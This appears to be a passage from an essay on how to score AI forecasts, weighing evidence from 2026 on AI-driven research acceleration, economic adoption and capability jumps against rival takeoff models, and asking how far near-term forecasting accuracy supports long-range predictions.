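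The exact wording of such a question would matter. In August, Anthropic said in the public version of a document that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR later calculated a factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version. A question that used ranges would have been safer than one about whether the factor had reached 2, because the answer to the latter would have depended on rounding and probably on who did the calculation.

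### A feedback loop or good tools

Good tools can double the pace of research once, without leading to further speedups. In a feedback loop, faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research again. A single measurement showing that the pace has doubled is consistent with either a one-time gain or a feedback loop.

Cotra's point that improvements get harder to find suggests how to tell the models apart. If AI sped up research by a fixed amount, researchers would use up the easy improvements sooner and progress would drift back towards its old rate. If AI got better at research just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty, progress would stay at about twice its old rate. In a strong loop, it would rise to four times that rate and then eight. METR's next estimate could therefore be more informative than the one it has just published.

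Suppose Ana and Ben forecast the pace that METR will report for October 2027, compared with the same baseline.

| Pace in October 2027 | Ana | Ben | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.5 times | 10% | 35% | 1.8 bits for Ben |
| 1.5 to 3 times | 35% | 55% | 0.7 bits for Ben |
| Above 3 times | 55% | 10% | 2.5 bits for Ana |

The expected evidence is 0.9 bits if Ana is right and 0.7 bits if Ben is right, nearly 20 times as much as from the Olympiad bet. They would have to agree on the method of analysis beforehand, because METR's alternative methods in 2026 produced results in both of the lower ranges.

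METR's other findings are mixed. It attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other causes contributed in late 2025, so the speed-up probably didn't begin as a pure feedback loop. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from increasing over the next year. That supports Ana, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

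OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) covers research tasks that staff handed to AI agents and that would take a person two to four hours. The agents completed an estimated 23% of them unaided in March and 46% in October. Doubling in seven months is fast, but the success rate can double only once more because it can't exceed 100%. The rate also depends on which tasks staff choose to delegate. If they hand over harder work as the agents improve, it understates progress.

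The agents' abilities are also uneven. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of tasks writing the code that runs finished models. Ben would expect people to spend more and more of their time on whatever the agents do badly, so those tasks would limit how fast progress goes. OpenAI seems to share some of this caution. In September, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reported that researchers were writing more code and running more experiments, but expected overall progress to lag behind these measures. People still chose the research priorities and judged which results to pursue.

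A 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours implies a 50% time horizon of very roughly two to three hours. METR had measured a similar horizon for GPT-5, 2 hours 17 minutes, on tidier tasks in August 2025, fourteen months earlier. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a much wider gap at 80% success, with horizons estimated from benchmark scores 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend or *AI 2027* would suggest. The slow growth matters more than the gap, because a feedback loop depends on real research tasks. But the data cover only four months and a changing mix of tasks, so they are weak evidence.

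METR's new open-ended tasks test the skills that people still supply. In one, AI systems had to design new evaluations for METR's researchers, who judged none of them useful. In another, they graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Sayash Kapoor, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised. His model gets no credit for that, since he apparently had not published a probability before the results came out. He and Ana could each now publish probabilities for when METR's staff will first find an AI-designed evaluation useful. If judgement improves as quickly as coding did, Ben's best candidate for a bottleneck will no longer be plausible.

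On balance, the evidence from 2026 suggests that AI has greatly sped up work at one leading company, mostly on tasks with clear answers. This slightly favors Ana, because a feedback loop needs such a speed-up to start. Nobody has yet measured a further speed-up caused by the first.

### Spread through the economy

Only Christiano's model requires dramatic economic growth before takeoff ends, and it doesn't require that growth by 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor's model requires adoption to stay slow.

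Software is a good place to look for slow adoption because programmers took up AI early and their tools are unusually good. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports on a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

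This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account. People still have to decide what to build, review the code, test the product and persuade others to use it, and AI had not sped up these steps to the same degree. Other possible explanations are that new software takes time to reach users, or that programmers are building more tools for themselves and their colleagues, which never appear as public releases.

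Something similar happened inside Anthropic, where staff merged eight times as much code while progress on models roughly doubled. The two comparisons use different baselines, but in both, most of the increase in code did not carry through to the result that mattered. Slow public adoption can't explain this at Anthropic, whose staff use its best models every day. The obstacles may lie in research and engineering generally, in which case they would also slow Ana's feedback loop.

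In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that building data centres has raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the money goes on imports, or by about 0.6% if the accompanying stock market boom is included. These numbers measure what people spend in the hope that AI will be useful. To support Christiano's model, output would have to rise because AI is doing useful work, and Furman calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

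Narayanan and Kapoor would expect small gains in 2026, but Yudkowsky and *AI 2027* would also lead us to expect them, and Christiano could accept them for a few more years. Christiano has given the only number on record, a 25% chance of very rapid growth before 2045. Narayanan and Kapoor have not said how much growth would contradict their model, so Furman's estimate is at most weak evidence for it.

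Revenue growth, by contrast, suggests that customers are adopting AI quickly, though their spending started from a low level. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026.

The apparent acceleration is partly an effect of averaging. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so their combined growth rate rises towards tenfold as Anthropic's share increases. Suppose one company earns $10 billion and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. Todd asks whether Anthropic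 can keep growing tenfold once it earns most of the revenue, which would be a good question for separating the models because Narayanan and Kapoor should expect growth to fall sharply as the eager customers run out.

The gap between coding activity and releases could also supply a question. Suppose coding activity doubles again by the end of 2028. A believer in slow adoption might give a 70% chance that releases will have grown by less than 30% over the same period, while a believer in Christiano's gradual takeoff might give 35%. Slow adoption would gain one bit over gradual takeoff if releases grow by less than 30%, and gradual takeoff would gain 1.1 bits over slow adoption otherwise. Because both forecasts assume that coding activity doubles, neither side could blame a miss on disappointing AI.

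### Jumps against smooth trends

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is the best recent candidate for the kind of sharp break Yudkowsky expects. Anthropic restricted access to it in April 2026, citing a leap in its ability to hack. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

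Seven months of extra progress is enough to matter to anyone defending a computer network, but it is small compared with the ten years or so that Christiano estimated for AlphaGo's successors. It also falls well short of his suggested standard for a break, which is a year with four times more change than any before. A year with seven extra months of progress would have 19 months' worth in total, or about 1.6 times the usual amount.

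Cybersecurity is a crowded, well-funded field, so a large break from trend there would have counted against Christiano's model. A jump of seven months seems closer to his view than to Yudkowsky's. However, neither had said how far ahead of trend a system would have to be to qualify as a break, or given a probability for one in 2026, so the evidence is suggestive but can't be scored.

Picking Mythos after the event is also a problem. Suppose a grader follows 20 independent measures, and each has a 5% chance of a seven-month jump in a given year even if progress is generally smooth. The chance of at least one jump that year is 64%. A fair test would list the measures in January and count in December how many of the full list had jumped.

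Public releases can make smooth progress look jumpy, because a company may improve a model steadily for months before outsiders see the whole gain at once. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single step at Mythos, with no change in the underlying rate of progress. Once METR included Anthropic's internal models, the data looked more like a sustained acceleration. A grader who had only the public models could have counted a jump in Yudkowsky's favour when the fuller record better fit a faster trend.

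The arrival of reasoning models in 2024 may be a better example for Yudkowsky. Epoch AI's April analysis found that they brought both a one-off jump and faster growth afterwards on three of its four measures, so one change in method had altered several trends in the busiest part of the field. Christiano could answer that the jump was modest and that the industry has since improved such models steadily. Deciding between them would require calculating how many months of progress at the earlier rate the jump equalled, and comparing the result with figures that both men had given in advance.

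Yudkowsky and Christiano could give their probabilities for the next change of method now. Suppose Yudkowsky gave a 30% chance that, by the end of 2028, some new method will put a leading company's models, counting internal ones, at least two years ahead of trend on a broad index, and Christiano gave 5%. Yudkowsky's model would score 2.6 bits more than Christiano's if this happened, and 0.4 bits less if it didn't.

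### Results that would favour each model

Forecasters would need to put probabilities on results like these before anyone could score their forecasts. "Bottlenecks" stands for the model in which shortages of hardware, data or ideas hold back progress.

| Model | Result that would favour it | Main rival it would count against |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | The pace of AI progress rises from twice the old rate to four times or more while the rest of the economy grows normally | Bottlenecks |
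| Christiano | Productivity and output growth climb steeply while people are still doing much of the AI research | Yudkowsky |
| Yudkowsky | A new method puts models years ahead of trend in a crowded field, with internal models included | Christiano |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | AI systems handle month-long projects reliably, but releases, downloads and productivity rise only slowly for years afterwards | Christiano |
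| Bottlenecks | The pace of AI progress falls back towards its old rate although companies use AI for more and more of the research | *AI 2027* |
| All of them | For the next year or two, longer time horizons on tasks with clear answers, more AI-written code, and higher AI revenue | None |

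## How far near-term accuracy supports trust in long-range forecasts

Suppose Ana and Ben register probabilities for AI developments over the next few years, and by 2029 Ana has the better score. We still have to work out whether she was lucky and, if she wasn't, how much her score should count when we judge their forecasts for 2040.

### How many questions it takes to rule out luck

The expected-evidence formula gives a rough estimate of how many questions it takes to distinguish accuracy from luck. In the Olympiad bet, the forecasts were 16% and 8%. If Yudkowsky's 16% was right, the bet would give him only 0.05 bits of evidence on average. Odds of 20:1 are 4.3 bits, so he would need about 87 independent questions like this one to expect to reach them. If the forecasts were 70% and 30%, and 70% was right, each question would yield 0.49 bits on average, and about nine would be enough.

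Those are averages, and a forecaster who gives the correct probability on every question can still score worse by chance. If one forecaster says 16% and the other says 8% on each of 87 questions, this happens about 16% of the time. If they say 70% and 30% on each of nine questions, it happens 10% of the time.

MacKay reaches similar numbers for the Brier score. Over 100 questions, a forecaster whose probabilities are always 10 points off has a 16% chance of beating someone who knows the true probabilities. Over 400 questions, the chance falls to 2%. When two forecasters typically differ by about 10 points, MacKay wants a lead of 0.02 in the average score over 100 questions before treating the lead as skill. He won York's 2010 football tournament, which had 64 matches, by 0.002, and concludes he probably got lucky.

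These calculations all assume independent questions. Suppose Ana and Ben disagree only about whether reinforcement learning will keep improving AI systems, which Ana thinks is 80% likely and Ben 20%. They agree that each milestone on a long list has an 83% chance if it does and a 17% chance if it doesn't. Ana therefore gives every milestone 70% and Ben gives every one 30%, as in the example where nine questions were enough. But even a thousand of these milestones can only show whether reinforcement learning kept improving AI systems, and Ana gave that four times the probability Ben did, so her lead can never exceed 4:1, or 2 bits.

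### When only the winner counts

Luck matters more in a contest with many entrants. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated a contest with 100 questions and 300 entrants, whose typical errors ranged evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate entrant, and the most accurate never won. The best entrants gave nearly the same probabilities, so they got nearly the same score. Less accurate entrants scored worse on average, but their forecasts varied more, and a few happened to err towards the actual outcome on most questions.

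The effect weakens when nobody is very accurate. When entrants' errors ranged from 15 to 45 points, better entrants were more likely to win, but many winners still came from well down the ranking. Aldous also warns that the simulation treats entrants' errors as independent, although people who study the same evidence tend to err in the same direction. If most entrants in an AI contest expect too little progress, somebody can win just by predicting more progress on every question.

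A prize for first place also gives forecasters a reason to misreport their beliefs. In *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025) analyse a contest that can be pictured as two people forecasting the toss of a weighted coin. The coin lands on one side 80% of the time, and only one contestant knows which side. For a single toss, the informed contestant does best by announcing certainty, and the uninformed one does best by picking 0% or 100% at random. The uninformed contestant then wins 35% of the time, but would win only 20% of the time by honestly saying 50%.

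With a long list of questions, the better forecaster may have the opposite incentive, to understate their confidence. Suppose an expert knows whether each event has a 90% or a 10% probability, while the rivals know nothing and say 50%. The expert is more likely to win by reporting 70% and 30% than by reporting the true probabilities, because cautious forecasts reduce the risk of losing an expected lead. Monroe and colleagues prove this for lists of 32 or more events, so adding questions doesn't always make forecasters honest. They also show that two contestants will report roughly what they believe if each has a real chance of winning and is unsure enough about what the other will report.

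*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a gamble that suits questions whose answers depend on the same event. A forecaster in 2023 who thinks the next US presidential election is a toss-up could pick a winner and answer every question about 2025 as if that person had won. The same gamble would work for AI forecasts. Suppose a training method has a 50% chance of working, and ten milestones will all happen if it works and none will if it doesn't. If the grader adds up ten separate base-2 log scores, a contestant who gives each milestone 50% scores −10. A contestant who gives each 90% scores −1.5 if the method works and −33 if it fails. The second contestant does far worse on average but may well win the contest half the time.

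MacKay's remedy is to make rewards proportional to the score, with no bonus for passing a threshold or finishing first. Public reputation doesn't work like that, since people remember whoever predicted the last surprise. Before giving them much credit, an onlooker should ask how many others were guessing and what else they predicted.

### The record of near-term AI forecasts

The oldest results concern AI systems much weaker than today's. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's research group commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the forecasters expected AI to score 12.7% by June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition problems, but the best score was 50.3%. They also expected 57% on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, and the result was about 68%. Both results were far out in the tails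 of the forecasters' distributions. The forecasters slightly overestimated progress at recognising images altered to fool the system.

The MATH forecast was too low only because a new model raised the record from about 7% to 50.3% on the day the question resolved. A day earlier, the forecast would have been too high. The forecasters' mistake was to give such a jump almost no probability.

A year later, in *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) used two benchmarks to rank Metaculus and his own forecasts first, followed by AI experts, superforecasters, and Hypermind. The experts and superforecasters had made no forecasts for 2023, so Steinhardt compared their 2024 forecasts with Metaculus's more recent forecasts for that year.

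The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament was larger, with 69 of its 111 questions resolved by June 2023. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found that the combined forecasts underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers, but had no overall bias across all the questions. The forecasts only narrowly beat chance, with an average log score of 0.70 compared with 2.17 for all the site's questions of the same type. Some of the questions were poor measures of AI progress, such as those that used the TOP500, a list of supercomputers that mostly run numerical simulations rather than AI.

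In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters made forecasts about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by 2025, including four about AI test results.

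| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters | Evidence for the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 1.2 bits |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 1.8 bits |
| QuALITY score (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 1.1 bits |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 1.9 bits |

Each percentage is the probability the group gave to what happened. The superforecasters' 2.3% is lower than the 5% a reader had inferred from their published percentiles, and would put Yudkowsky's 16% ahead of them by 2.8 bits. Both groups underestimated progress. The rows sum to a 6-bit lead for the experts, or about 65:1, but this sum treats four tests of language models as independent. Faster general progress in such models would raise all four scores, so the true lead is probably much smaller.

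Across all resolved questions, experts answering within their own fields and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, perhaps partly because the experts' larger errors on climate technology offset their lead on AI. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the price was $7.50. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. Their lead on AI may therefore be partly due to general optimism about their own fields.

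The AI Digest's survey of 421 people at the start of 2025 produced better forecasts. Epoch AI reports that half of the respondents thought machines would outperform people at every task by 2030, so they expected unusually fast AI progress.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
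| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, annualised | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The respondents overestimated progress at fixing software, underestimated progress at hacking, and came close on mathematics and research. Some who gave low forecasts for hacking thought companies would avoid publishing alarming scores, so an assumption about what companies would publish made their forecasts of ability less accurate. The survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure for revenue of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Even starting from $6.4 billion, the threefold growth that the more optimistic respondents assumed would have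 given only $19 billion.

Cotra came third in the survey, but only ten questions resolved, and Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks tend to rise together. Her good result is therefore weak evidence of her skill and even weaker evidence about the model in her 2020 report, which she had since revised.

Forecasts for 2026 were again too low. In August 2025, Todd forecast that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, more than most of a panel of experts and superforecasters expected (Todd, 2026, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

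Mathematics produced the largest misses. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year. That September, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem.

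Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Until about 2023, the record fit Narayanan and Kapoor's model fairly well, as test scores exceeded forecasts and wider effects lagged behind, but AI revenue no longer fits that pattern.

### From the next two years to 2040

The best argument for trusting long-range forecasts more when near-term ones prove accurate is that the same beliefs often produce both. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that the original AI Futures Model used METR's time horizons to predict when an automated coder would arrive. A wrong belief about how quickly those horizons grow would make both the forecast for next year and the predicted arrival date wrong.

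Suppose the horizon is 16 hours today and an automated coder needs a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year. That takes seven doublings, which is 28 months if horizons double every four months and 49 months if they double every seven. A year or two of measurements should show which rate is closer, but it would not test whether 2,000 hours is the right requirement. If the coder actually needs 16,000 hours, three more doublings will add 12 to 21 months, so a forecaster who predicted horizons perfectly would still have the date wrong.

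To judge which of a forecaster's beliefs deserve more trust, a grader needs the forecaster's reasoning as well as the number. Steinhardt had published his reasons for expecting higher MATH scores, so he could later compare them with what caused the improvement. He had identified most of the causes but forgotten that developers would train larger models on more data. If his number had been right for the wrong reasons, it would have given little support to his forecasts for later years.

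Other forecasters agree about the near term but disagree about what it implies. Epoch AI points out that people can have long timelines without expecting slow progress on benchmarks, because they may doubt that benchmarks measure progress towards AGI. It contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil on this point. Even a perfect record of predicting benchmark scores would not settle this disagreement. The adversarial collaboration on AI risk had the same problem. The answer to its best shared question for 2030 would close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides.

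Near-term accuracy may also come from a skill that stops working when conditions change. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. Neither algorithm uses any theory about AI in 2040. Someone who forecasts well in the same way has shown that recent trends continued, but Ana's claim about 2040 is that a trend will bend once AI does most of the research.

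Extending a trend also requires choosing which trend to extend. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and it wasn't clear whether the faster rate would last. Todd often forecast something halfway between the old and new rates, which is partly why Todd's early forecasts were too low. Ana and Ben would face the same choice on a larger scale if AI took over research.

Some evidence suggests that forecasting skill depends on the type of question. Alexander reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but that about a year ago the Forecasting Research Institute found them significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a market crash. The institute is now testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay many times from the same position with one thing changed. A similar experiment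 could check whether players who predict the next ten turns well also predict how the game ends.

Prieto's results are only weak evidence that accuracy holds up over longer ranges. Forecasts about two years ahead were not clearly worse than forecasts less than a year ahead, but neither group was much better than chance, so accuracy had little room to fall. Two years is also a small part of the time until 2040.

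These doubts limit how much near-term results can support a long-range forecast. Suppose an onlooker starts at even odds between Ana's and Ben's models of 2040, and thinks there is a 50% chance that whichever model does better now will also be right later and a 50% chance that the near-term record is irrelevant. If near-term questions favor Ana's model by 20:1, the onlooker should put 73% on her model of 2040. At a million to one, the figure rises only to 75%. An onlooker who thinks there is a 20% chance that the near-term record is relevant should never go above 60%.

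Once Ana has a clear lead, more questions of the same kind are almost no use to this onlooker. Evidence about how near-term accuracy relates to long-range accuracy would help more. For example, measuring whether the first speed-up of AI research causes a second would test a step that Ana's forecast for 2040 needs.

### Do accurate forecasters hold different long-range views?

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If near-term accuracy were a good guide to the distant future, we might expect the more accurate forecasters to have leaned towards one view of these risks.

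This is evidence against a strong relationship between forecasting skill and long-range views, but it can't rule out a weak one, because the accuracy scores partly reflect luck. If only a fifth of the variation in those scores came from skill, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.22, which a study of 169 people should usually detect. A true correlation of 0.2 would appear as about 0.09, which such a study could easily miss. The scores also combined questions about AI with questions about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, and someone may be good at forecasting one of these but not the others.

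The 2025 survey covered only AI and also found no clear difference in accuracy. People who expected machines to surpass humans at everything by 2030 made more aggressive benchmark forecasts than people who expected it later. The second group scored slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only ten questions, the survey could easily have missed a real advantage for either group.

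Even a strong correlation would show only what accurate forecasters believe about the distant future, and no dataset can yet test whether they are right. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to collect more evidence about these beliefs. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* proposes to identify the members of the institute's standing panel who are most accurate on questions such as coding benchmarks, then look at what they believe about other topics.

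That panel has already revised its long-range views. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from summer 2025 about AI's impact by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's answers hardly changed. The institute published no earlier AGI dates to compare with its new conditional medians, 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, so we know that the panel's expectations of impact rose but not how far its AGI dates moved.

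Superforecasters had underestimated AI more than the experts in the earlier tournament, and on this panel they changed their forecasts about twice as much. They also now expect some milestones sooner than the experts do. For example, their median date for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success is 2028, compared with the experts' 2030. This is what we would expect if they had learned from their misses, though nine months of news could have changed their forecasts for other reasons. Across the panel, 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first answer.

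The panel may still be underestimating near-term progress. Its experts and superforecasters expected the 80% time horizon to reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. METR reported a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

Long-range answers are also sensitive to wording. Sarma and colleagues report that different phrasings of the same question can shift the median date by 10 to 15 years. The estimate from one large survey of AI researchers moved by 13 years between two editions a year apart, so a change of wording can shift the date as much as a year of evidence. Anyone using Ana's near-term record to support her date for AGI should first check that she gives roughly the same date when the question is worded differently.

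More of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, eight years after the forecasts, allowing a first comparison of forecasters' medium-range accuracy with their beliefs about 2100. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, to which the experts gave a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. The experts would outscore the superforecasters by 3.2 bits if he has, and trail them by 0.12 bits if he has not.
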